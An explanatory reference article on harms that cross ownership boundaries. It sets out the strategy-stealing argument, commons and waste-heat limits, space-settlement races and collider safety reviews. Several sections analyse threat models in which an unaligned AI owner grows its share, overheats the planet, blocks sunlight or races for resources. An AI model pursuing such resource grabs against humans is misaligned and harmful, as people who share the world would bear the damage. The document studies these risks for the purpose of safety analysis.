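# Harms that cross ownership boundaries when unaligned AI or rival actors control part of the world

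## What does it mean to harm others from inside your own holdings?

An owner's *holding* is the set of resources, such as land, energy and computers, that the owner controls and can use without anyone else's consent. A cross-boundary harm is damage that an owner does to others using only its own holding. A farmer can pump a shared aquifer dry from a well on private land, and a reactor fire in one country can drop fallout on the next. Economists treat such cases as a problem of prices, and international lawyers treat them as a problem of duties between states. Moral philosophers also ask whether an event can wrong people whom it never touches. More recently, writing on advanced artificial intelligence has raised the question for scenarios in which humans own part of the world, AI systems with other goals own the rest, and the property at stake may include whole star systems.

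### The strategy-stealing argument

Much of the AI discussion starts from a scenario in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. An unaligned AI pursues goals that the people it affects do not share; the standard example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Humans might hope that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources then go to things they like. But the AI might invest better or build faster than they do, and its share might grow to 10% and then to most of the total.

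Christiano's reason for hope is a symmetry argument he takes from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 parties are in the same position, so each should expect a hundredth of the total.

Taylor proves a general version in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on an unknown fact about the environment. They are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is also symmetric, so players who swap actions swap shares. Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. Taylor shows that, for any given policy of the remaining players, the coalition has a policy that gets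 it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is.

The proof divides the majority into k − 1 teams, each the size of the minority, and lets any leftover players act as they like. Each team draws its actions, independently of the other teams, from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. The teams and the minority are then interchangeable, so by symmetry all k groups expect the same share, and the minority cannot expect more than 1/k. With k = 100, the humans can expect at least 99%.

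The majority needs no special secrecy or unity for this, because each team coordinates only as closely as the minority does. The guarantee cannot be improved in general, since a reply to Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition of almost two thirds cannot get more than half. Taylor saw the copying as the weak spot. How to gain resources depends on one's position, so the majority has to adapt the minority's plan to its own circumstances, and Taylor did not think it was obvious how.

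Christiano calls this requirement the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means imitation. If an unaligned AI would make money by running a certain business, an AI that works for humans can run the same business and pay the profits to them. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

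Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail. The first is that people learn to build smart AI systems but not aligned ones, which would leave them with no aligned AI to copy strategies with. The other ten include threats, recklessness and the burden of keeping fragile human bodies alive. He still thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on while studying the exceptions.

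Even with the exceptions set aside, the argument covers only how much influence each party ends up with, not what the AI does with its 1% share. In Taylor's game the shares always add up to 1, so no player can shrink or destroy the prize, even one who would prefer to. Christiano explicitly makes a similar assumption that, except by causing extinction, human decisions hardly change which long-run outcomes are possible, because those depend mostly on facts about distant stars. On this view, decisions matter mainly by changing how much weight each set of preferences carries.

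That exception is large for anyone who shares a world with a careless actor, and imitating the AI does not remove it. Copying an AI's investments makes humans as rich as the AI, but copying its dangerous experiment adds a second danger without protecting them from the first.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, pointed out in the comments under Christiano's post that people were using one phrase for two claims. The narrow claim is that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence. The stronger claim adds that, given the nature of the universe and human values, capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai thought that he and Christiano had both slid from one claim to the other. Someone can accept the narrow claim, and even grant that humans hold 99% of the influence forever, and still doubt that the result will be good.

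### Spillovers and commons

A factory upstream of a fishery is an everyday case with the same structure. The factory owns its site and machinery, and the fishery owns its boats, sheds and jetty. When the factory empties waste into the river, the fishery's catch falls by half. Nobody has trespassed or taken any fish, and the fishery still owns everything it did before.

The lost catch is a *spillover*, or what economists call an externality, which is an effect of one owner's activity on others that the owner does not pay for. Because dead fish cost the factory nothing, it gains by dumping even when the fishery loses far more than the factory saves. Spillovers can also be welcome, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door. The river is a *commons*, meaning that many depend on it and it is hard to stop anyone from using or degrading it. Even if the fishery's owner bought the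 other 99% of the valley, the factory would still be upstream and could still pollute the fishery's water.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" gave the standard account of how a commons is ruined. Suppose ten herders share an open pasture, and one more cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 worth of damage to the grazing. All ten share the damage, so the owner gains 1 and loses only 0.2. Every herder therefore adds a cow, and each gains 1 but loses 2, ending up worse off by 1. Many readers concluded that users of a commons can never save it themselves, and that a government must step in or someone must own the land.

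The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades checking that conclusion and found it too sweeping. Her group screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources. Of 44 comparable groups of inshore fishers, 33 had made their own rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. In laboratory versions of the problem, groups of eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool that lost value with overuse. A group would have earned most by putting a total of 36 tokens in the pool. Theory predicted 64, and groups who could not talk put in even more. Groups who could talk, and who chose to set up their own system of fines, reached 90% of the best possible result.

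So the tragedy Hardin described can happen but is not inevitable. But in the systems that lasted, users had decided who was allowed in, watched one another and punished rule-breakers. Strangers who could not communicate behaved much as Hardin feared. Owners who live light years apart, or who cannot understand each other's machines, seem more like these strangers.

Ostrom's farmers and fishers also shared an interest in having water and fish next year, and an AI owner might not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the two situations in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. In what he calls negative-sum dynamics, such as an arms race, competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative, so an agreement could in principle help them all, however hard it is to reach. In other conflicts, no such agreement exists. Carlsmith imagines "locust" values, whose holders want only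 to consume resources as fast as possible and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maker would accept a slower race because it wants something left to make paperclips from, but a locust would not. Carlsmith leaves open whether such values are realistic. He also lists milder cases that are easier to believe, in which a rival may gain by methods that involve suffering or put everyone at risk, because it does not mind either.

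### Share, risk and damage in one formula

A formula helps to keep the size of a holding apart from the dangers outside it. It is this reference's own illustration and not a result from the literature. Let s be the share of the world that humans hold, and v the value of the whole world if its owners used it well. Let q be the chance that some other owner destroys everything. Let D be the harm that other owners do short of that, including anything of negative worth that they create, averaged over the possibilities. Then

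value kept = (1 − q) × s × v − D

If v is 100 and s is 0.99, humans keep 99 when other owners pose no danger. If q is 0.10 and D is 20, they keep 0.9 × 99 − 20 = 69.1. Raising their share from 99% to 99.9% would increase this to 69.91, a gain of 0.81. Lowering q by one percentage point instead would gain them 0.99. If D were above 90 and q stayed at 0.10, the total would be negative at every possible value of s.

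These figures are arbitrary, and they generously assume that s is safe. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and that for humans facing far more capable AI, this can be less than they had before AI existed. The formula also oversimplifies by having value rise in proportion to resources. If people value the second half of the universe less than the first, gaining a larger share matters even less than in the example, and the dangers matter more by comparison.

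A defender of the strategy-stealing picture can better reply that q and D depend on s, since an owner with few resources can presumably do little. Suppose an AI holds 1% of the world, and each unit of its resources can do at most as much harm as a unit of human resources can do good. Then D is at most 1, and the humans keep at least 98. Christiano makes a related point at the end of his essay. He expects that a large coalition of humans can simply stop a minority's bad behaviour, so the coalition need not copy that behaviour.

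This reply is sound for harms like factory waste, which grows with output, but weak where a small holding is enough to do all the damage, as one laboratory is enough to breed a pathogen. An owner's share of resources is therefore a good measure of its income but a rather poor measure of how much harm it can do. A majority can also stop only the harms that it learns of in time and has the reach to prevent.

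### Five channels and a threat

Harm can get out of a holding, or matter outside it, through five channels.

- An owner may use up or degrade a commons, such as an atmosphere, a band of useful orbits or the unclaimed matter of space.
- An owner may cause a destructive accident that does not stop at its border, the extreme case being false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
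- A self-replicator, meaning a machine, organism or program that makes working copies of itself, may escape from its owner and go on multiplying with other people's resources.
- An owner may pollute the information that everyone relies on, by pouring out falsehoods or cheap imitations until others can no longer tell what is true.
- Something may happen wholly inside a holding, such as the suffering of minds that run on its owner's computers, which people elsewhere regard as terrible even though it never reaches them.

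The fifth channel differs from the others because nothing crosses the border, and some readers will doubt that it belongs on the list. The idea behind it already appears in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper describes a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can spend the galaxy on simulations of themselves or on something that everyone values. Everyone does better if all of them choose what everyone values, but each has a selfish reason not to. The example works only if people care what happens in galaxies they do not own. If they can gain from a good thing there, they can presumably lose from a bad one. Whether a *meddling preference* (a preference about what other owners do with their own holdings) gives anyone a complaint is a further question.

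Forethought has also proposed rules for a settled galaxy that match part of the list. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls for a universal code under which every owner must respect property rights, must not destroy the universe and must not create astronomical amounts of suffering. The last two rules would be unnecessary if secure property were enough.

Deliberate threats are a sixth, strategic route. An owner who could do harm through any of the five channels can demand resources in exchange for refraining. If the humans agree, the harm need never happen, so q and D in the formula might both stay at zero. But s would still fall, because the humans would have given up part of their 99%.

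## Can one owner use up what everyone shares?

All owners on Earth shed heat through the same sky. An owner can buy its own land, mine its own fuel and build its own power plants, but the heat from those plants mixes into air and oceans that nobody owns. That heat can leave the Earth only as radiation into space, and the planet radiates more only by becoming hotter. The Earth's capacity to shed heat at a tolerable temperature is therefore a commons, and a single owner could in principle use it up.

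### Why energy use ends as heat

A power plant turns part of its fuel's energy into electricity and immediately loses the rest as heat. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, note that a typical coal plant releases two units of heat for each unit of electricity, and that nuclear plants are no more efficient. The electricity also becomes heat when it is used. A train's motion turns into heat in its brakes and the air, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre heats the air or liquid that cools the chips.

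Better chips produce less heat per calculation, but physics sets a minimum. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, estimate that ordinary logic releases about 100,000 times that minimum. Because 100,000 is about 17 doublings, an owner whose computing doubled every year would use up the whole possible gain in about 17 years.

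Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a warm surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Earth receives about 340 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over the globe. It reflects 30% of this and absorbs about 240 W/m². Without greenhouse gases, the surface would radiate that much at 255 K, or −18 °C. Earth's surface averages 288 K because greenhouse gases absorb much of the outgoing radiation and send part of it back.

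Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put all this into one equation:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere (1,360 W/m²), A is the reflected fraction, Q is the waste heat that people add per square metre, and τ is a number below 1 that stands for the obstructing atmosphere. For small Q, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3 °C. The equation leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground, so it tends to underestimate the warming. It gives 0.36 °C of warming from the heat that the continental United States and western Europe might release in 2100, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in a full climate simulation.

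### How much room is left

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts). Spread over Earth's surface, that is 0.04 W/m². Greenhouse gases from human activity add 2.7 W/m², nearly 70 times as much.

Some papers, including one by Curtis and Lugauer that cites earlier work without a derivation, give 0.1 W/m² for waste heat. That figure would need 51 TW, two and a half times what people use. Choosing the wrong area does not explain the discrepancy, since dividing by land area alone gives 0.14 W/m² and dividing by the disc that Earth turns towards the Sun gives 0.16 W/m². The figure may come from rounding 0.04 to the nearest power of ten. The discrepancy hardly affects the long run, because growth of 2.3% a year would bring waste heat to 0.1 W/m² in 40 years.

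Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.7 W/m² of heating. The equation above gives a surface warming of a little over 1 °C for that much heating, and feedbacks would raise it to around 3 °C. Waste heat would add the same 3.7 W/m² if power use rose about 92-fold, to some 1,900 TW.

The table shows how long that would take at various growth rates. The second column starts from all human energy use, the third from an owner who uses 1% of it, and the fourth from the world's data centres. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) attributes 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 to AI, though this figure appears to cover all data centres. That share is roughly 50 gigawatts, or 0.0001 W/m².

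| Growth per year | All human use (0.04 W/m²) | One owner with 1% (0.0004 W/m²) | Data centres (0.0001 W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 455 years | 920 years | 1,060 years |
| 2.3% | 200 years | 400 years | 460 years |
| 15% | 32 years | 65 years | 75 years |
| 100% (yearly doubling) | 6.5 years | 13 years | 15 years |

World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, so the 2.3% row roughly continues that trend. The 15% row uses the recent growth rate of data centres.

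Balbi and Lingam estimate when a planet would stop being habitable, using two thresholds: warming of 6 °C, which some ecological models suggest is enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, and warming of about 42 °C, at which a planet starts losing its water to space. If energy use grows 1% a year, they find that habitable conditions are lost within about 1,000 years. They count from around 1800, however, and energy use has since grown about 2% a year, so the world is ahead of that schedule. Starting their equation from today's consumption gives about 630 years to reach the first threshold and 840 to reach the second.

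These times assume energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in fuels such as coal, uranium or the hydrogen that fusion reactors would use. Solar power is different because the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. A panel adds heat only if it absorbs light that the ground beneath would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, a perfectly black panel on ground that reflects 30% of sunlight adds 0.3 units of heat for each unit it absorbs. If it turns a fifth of the light into electricity, it adds 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, compared with 3 for a nuclear plant. Over dark ground or sea, it adds almost no heat.

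Solar power is limited, though, by the light that falls on an owner's panels. Covering the whole planet with perfect absorbers would also warm it by about 27 °C. Fusion has no such limit. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans could supply today's energy use for 25 billion years, so getting rid of the heat would become a problem for an owner with fusion long before fuel ran out.

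### Is the limit 6.5 years away?

Zhu and Zhu warn in *Part II* that accumulating heat will breach planetary limits in less than 6.5 years, and they propose AI's heat as a new planetary boundary. They estimate that the climate can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before it warms by a further 0.3 °C, which on their figures would bring it to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. They get 6.5 years by dividing that heat by the 2.19 × 10²² joules that Earth gains each year, an imbalance of 1.36 W/m² between the energy it receives and the energy it sheds.

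That division does not include AI. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the imbalance. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present but never estimate it. On the 2024 figures it is about 0.007% of the imbalance, and it would still be only 0.03% if data centres had since quadrupled their power use. Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which runaway computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. Even five years would require an extra 200 TW on average, ten times all the power that people now use.

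A month later, Zhu and Zhu (2026) undercut the AI reading themselves in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*. They calculate that all direct heat from human activity amounts to 1/36 of the imbalance, and that ending it completely would barely change the timeline. Data centres warm the planet more through carbon dioxide from the gas and coal plants that power many of them, which is part of the ordinary climate problem.

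Nachtrieb and Smith make a different mistake. They calculate that waste heat could bring Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years, but they apply the 15% annual growth rate of data centres to all human energy use, which is about 400 times what data centres use. Starting from data centres' own consumption gives about 107 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, rightly points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it boiled. Waste heat from data centres growing at 15% a year would pass Balbi and Lingam's 6 °C mark in just under 90 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons to expect slower growth, including electricity prices and more efficient hardware.

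### Why a small owner could still fill the sky

At current growth rates, the problem is therefore decades or centuries away. In the bottom row of the table, however, an owner that starts with 1% of the world's power use and doubles its use every year adds 3.7 W/m² on its own in about 13 years. Over the same period, the other 99%, growing at 2% a year, adds only another 0.01 W/m². Halving the owner's starting share delays the point at which it adds 3.7 W/m² by only one year.

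The owner also has little reason to stop. If damage falls evenly, an owner of 1% of the world bears 1% of it, much like a herder on Hardin's pasture. An unaligned AI might bear even less, since chips tolerate temperatures that kill crops and people. In Curtis and Lugauer's economic model, the whole economy can grow in the long run only as fast as heat per unit of output falls. (Their simulated temperatures are not forecasts, because the model omits the greenhouse effect and sets waste heat high enough to produce today's climate without it.) They expect rising damage to draw investment into heat-saving technology. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but an owner who bears 1% of the damage has one hundredth of the incentive.

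Nobody has yet doubled a large industry's energy use every year for a decade. Doing so would probably take factories that build more factories with almost no human labour. Heat would also be a local obstacle. If the owner held 1% of the world's land, using 1,900 TW there would release nearly 1,300 W/m² of heat day and night, about as strong as sunlight above the atmosphere. The owner would have to move that heat into the wind and the sea, which would spread it to everyone else.

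Waste heat is easier to deal with than carbon dioxide for two reasons. It does not build up in the air, so the extra heating stops as soon as the plants shut down, although warm oceans take longer to cool. People could also offset it with reflective particles in the air or shades in space, which would have to turn away about 1.6% of the sunlight Earth absorbs to balance 3.7 W/m². But others would then be paying to offset heat that the owner produced.

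### Moving industry into orbit

Balbi and Lingam suggest that a growing civilisation could escape the limit by generating its power and shedding its heat off the planet. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, describe orbit as a "thermal quarantine zone" for computing. Cooling is difficult there because a satellite in a vacuum can shed heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at 300 K that radiates from both faces sheds about 920 watts per square metre by the Stefan–Boltzmann law, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of radiator. In *Part II*, a month later, Zhu and Zhu doubted that low orbit could relieve much of the load. Companies are still pursuing the idea. Nachtrieb and Smith (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin) report that SpaceX has applied to US regulators to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

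Low orbit is a commons. Objects there collide at around 10 kilometres a second, and each collision scatters fragments that can cause more collisions. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite struck a working American one, leaving about 2,000 fragments large enough to track. If N objects share a band of orbits, the collision rate grows roughly with N², while the thin upper air removes objects at a rate roughly proportional to N. Above some density, collisions create debris faster than the air removes it, and debris can keep building up even if all launches stop. An owner who launches a large fleet raises the risk for everyone else's satellites but bears only its own losses.

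Large collectors would also compete for sunlight. Moving 1,900 TW of industry into orbit would take about 4.6 million square kilometres of solar panels at 30% efficiency, equal to 3.6% of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. Satellites that circle above the line between day and night would cast no shadow on the ground, but that orbit has limited room. Collectors closer to the Sun are a bigger worry. A swarm scattered at random inside Earth's orbit and covering a tenth of the sky as seen from the Sun would dim Earth's sunlight by a tenth. Before feedbacks, this would cool the surface by about 7 °C, roughly the difference between today and the last ice age.

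Earth receives only 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so an owner who wanted the rest could easily let Earth's share through. Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would do so. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it would not, because an AI that wants as much energy as possible has a use for all of it. He compared it to a billionaire with $170 billion, who does not give a stranger $77 merely because that is the same tiny fraction of a fortune. Paul Christiano has argued that we should expect the opposite, because sparing humans would take so few resources that an AI would do it if it cared about them even very slightly.

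The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an AI that humans failed to align would care about them at all. The share of the Sun's output it would have to give up to spare Earth also depends on engineering. Sunlight reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, so a swarm halfway between them would need a gap much wider than Earth, which would let through about five millionths of the Sun's output. A swarm outside Earth's orbit would block none of Earth's sunlight, but the heat it gives off could still do harm. A complete shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, unless built to radiate only outwards, would expose Earth to about 340 W/m² of infrared, more than Earth now absorbs from the Sun.

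If humans hold most of the resources, they could offer to pay for the gap instead of relying on kindness. But they would be paying for light that no owner has had to claim before.

### Racing for stars that nobody owns

Most of the resources within reach belong to nobody yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) asks what happens when settlers race for them. He imagines "oases", such as stars, scattered through empty space. A small ship, or "seed", lands at an oasis and grows a colony, which uses local resources to launch more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so each one goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that settlers' values vary and that the process runs for a long time.

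The number of successful daughter colonies that each colony can expect, before any are lost to earlier arrivals, is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the wealth that the colony has gathered for launching, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Suppose that colonies at the frontier average 100 successful daughters each. Some colony could instead leave sooner or build faster, costlier ships, and accept 50 daughters that arrive earlier. Those daughters find the next oases empty, and the frontier now consists of their descendants. Another line can undercut them in the same way, trading more daughters for more speed.

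The process stops only when G, the average number of surviving successors per colony, has fallen to 1 and each colony spends everything the oasis gave it. Hanson writes this as choosing the strategy that maximises x/T, the distance between colonies divided by the time between landings, subject to G being at least 1. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because settlers who prefer to stay and build are no longer at the front.

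Sturdier ships are also worth buying. If every light year carries the same risk, halving it turns a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the trip into one in a million. Hanson concludes that a trillion plain ships are worth a million that are twice as hardy, or a thousand that are four times as hardy. Frontier colonies would pay enormous sums for protection.

Settlers who fall behind inherit the same preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting societies. As empty oases become scarce, they stay longer at each one and accept poorer ones. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers may likewise leave starlight and the mass inside stars mostly unused, because large projects to collect them take too long to benefit anyone in a race. He suggests this could explain why the galaxy looks unused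 even if settlers once swept through it. Astronomers have not seen the wall of activity he predicts at the edge of such a wave of settlement.

Much depends on the assumption that nobody can enforce claims. On a mailing list in March 1998, Wei Dai suggested that other colonists nearby could do the policing. Hanson answered that rules would slow down the settlers who followed them, and that the effort needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with the lead. Wei Dai then proposed that regions would race only at their borders and might leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to tell. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) makes coordination the central variable, with settlers' behavior depending on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

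The selection Hanson describes would tend to produce Carlsmith's locusts, who want only to consume as fast as possible. Hanson's settlers may begin with ordinary aims, but those in the lead may end up acting like locusts because the others fall behind. Carlsmith describes a similar drift, in which agents who come to value growth or power for its own sake gain a small advantage and spread.

Such agents have no reason to join an agreement to slow the race, and if war between settlements favours attackers, they would also enjoy the arms race that everyone else resents. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would probably need limits on competition, at least against locust-like values, such as a ban on creating agents that hold them. He also finds this frightening, because the power to forbid certain minds could serve a tyranny or freeze a culture in place. Locusts would need intelligence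 to build spaceships and outwit rivals, so he thinks that if consciousness comes with intelligence, their world might still contain something of value.

### How much would really burn?

The best reason to doubt that racers would waste most of the universe is that speed has a ceiling. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what a civilisation could achieve if it could turn matter entirely into energy. If a fraction f of its mass goes into probes and the rest into launching them, the probes travel at

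v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Spending half the mass on launch energy gives 87% of light speed. Spending nine tenths gives 99.5%, which is only 15% faster, and leaves a fifth as much mass for probes. Beyond that, extra fuel buys almost nothing. Dust and radiation set limits of their own, since at these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a small probe.

Sandberg and Hanson differ most over the length of the jumps. Hanson assumes that settlers hop from star to star, which gives selection many generations to favour speed, while Sandberg assumes that they send probes directly to distant galaxies, which allows few generations and little selection. Even if settlers wanted to go as fast as physics permits, the region they would have to strip for energy would be very small compared with the region they could reach. They could also match the locusts' speed until the last reachable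 galaxy is taken and only then build what they want, provided their descendants keep to the plan. Computers can resist the kind of drift that changes living things by checking copies of the plan against one another.

Starting with more wealth helps the majority. Sandberg finds that when two mature groups leave the same place at the same time, the richer one wins every target, because it can send the same probes to the same places with more energy. But a poorer group can win by using a strategy the richer one didn't anticipate. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of light speed at first, but it gathers resources from nearby stars, launches again and arrives after 214 years. The richer group could have used the same strategy if it had thought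 of it before launching.

The size of any loss therefore depends on unsettled physics. A commenter under Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, and so estimated the expected loss from leaving locusts unchecked at around 20% of the future's value. The commenter gave no model for either number.

Sandberg does not think his result makes unregulated settlement safe. Once rivals are all at the speed limit, each may keep launching probes as "lottery tickets" in the hope that one arrives first, and this can use up any amount of material. Burning resources early also wastes them because computation will need much less energy in the distant future, when the universe is far colder. He puts the possible loss at a factor of 10³⁰. Nobody can enforce an agreement made later over such distances, so he warns that much could be wasted if the groups lose contact before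 they set good ground rules.

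## Can an experiment in one territory destroy everyone else's?

A dangerous experiment might give an owner's neighbours no time to notice and object, whereas waste heat and orbital debris build up over years. Physicists have checked several times whether work on a single site could destroy the planet, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. Each time they concluded that it could not, and the work went ahead, though most of the people who would have died if the physicists were wrong had no part in the decision.

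### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If the bomb made nearby nitrogen fuse, and the heat made the next layer of air fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as later saying it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending mankind.

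Teller's colleagues soon calculated that the fire would go out, and the first test took place in July 1945. A year later Teller and two others wrote up the argument. They compared the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for example, that any two nuclei that touched at high enough energy would fuse. The calculated losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

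At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to fission more than a million kilograms of material with perfect efficiency, and the bombs of 1945 fissioned about one kilogram each. The three scientists still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. Seawater would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

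### Why physicists trusted the colliders

A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, press reports suggested that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate whether the collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, trigger false vacuum decay, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, commissioned similar reviews of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008.

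The reviewers relied mainly on the fact that cosmic rays already cause the same kind of collisions naturally. Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly protons, and some carry far more energy than any machine can supply. When one hits a proton at rest, most of its energy carries the debris forward, and only about √(2Em) is available to make anything new, where E is the cosmic ray's energy and m is the energy of a proton's mass, 0.94 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). At the LHC two beams meet head-on, so nearly all of the 14,000 GeV in each proton collision is available. A cosmic ray needs about 100 million GeV to match that, and such particles have been striking the Earth for billions of years. The most energetic one on record carried about 300 billion GeV, enough for a collision with more than 50 times the available energy of the LHC's. CERN's reviewers estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth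 had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme at least a hundred thousand times over.

The comparison with cosmic rays has two gaps. First, the debris of a cosmic-ray collision flies through the Earth at enormous speed, whereas a collider could make a black hole slow enough to stay. The reviewers answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and astronomers see many such stars that are billions of years old. Second, nobody would be alive to observe a planet that a disaster had destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this using the date the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed about nine billion years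 after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated that such disasters strike a given planet less than once in a billion years.

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy and CERN in a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the LHC until someone had reviewed its safety again. The judge dismissed the case without having to decide whether the LHC was safe, because the American contribution was too small a part of the project for US environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, also without having to decide the safety question. It held that a speculative fear was not a legal injury, and that no order to the US government could stop a machine that CERN ran.

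### How much is a tiny probability worth?

Physicists published no odds that the LHC would make a fatal black hole, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In a talk at Oxford, however, the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

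P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

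Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that a risk estimate is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the doses. A risk estimate can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves something out, even when the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

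Both of the one-in-a-thousand figures are illustrative, so the example does not imply that the LHC carried a one-in-a-million risk. Even if the safety argument were flawed, disaster might be far less likely than one in a thousand. Additional arguments also help if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC reviewers had more than one argument. According to standard theory, tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, and the evidence from old, dense stars still applies if that theory is wrong.

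### A bubble in empty space

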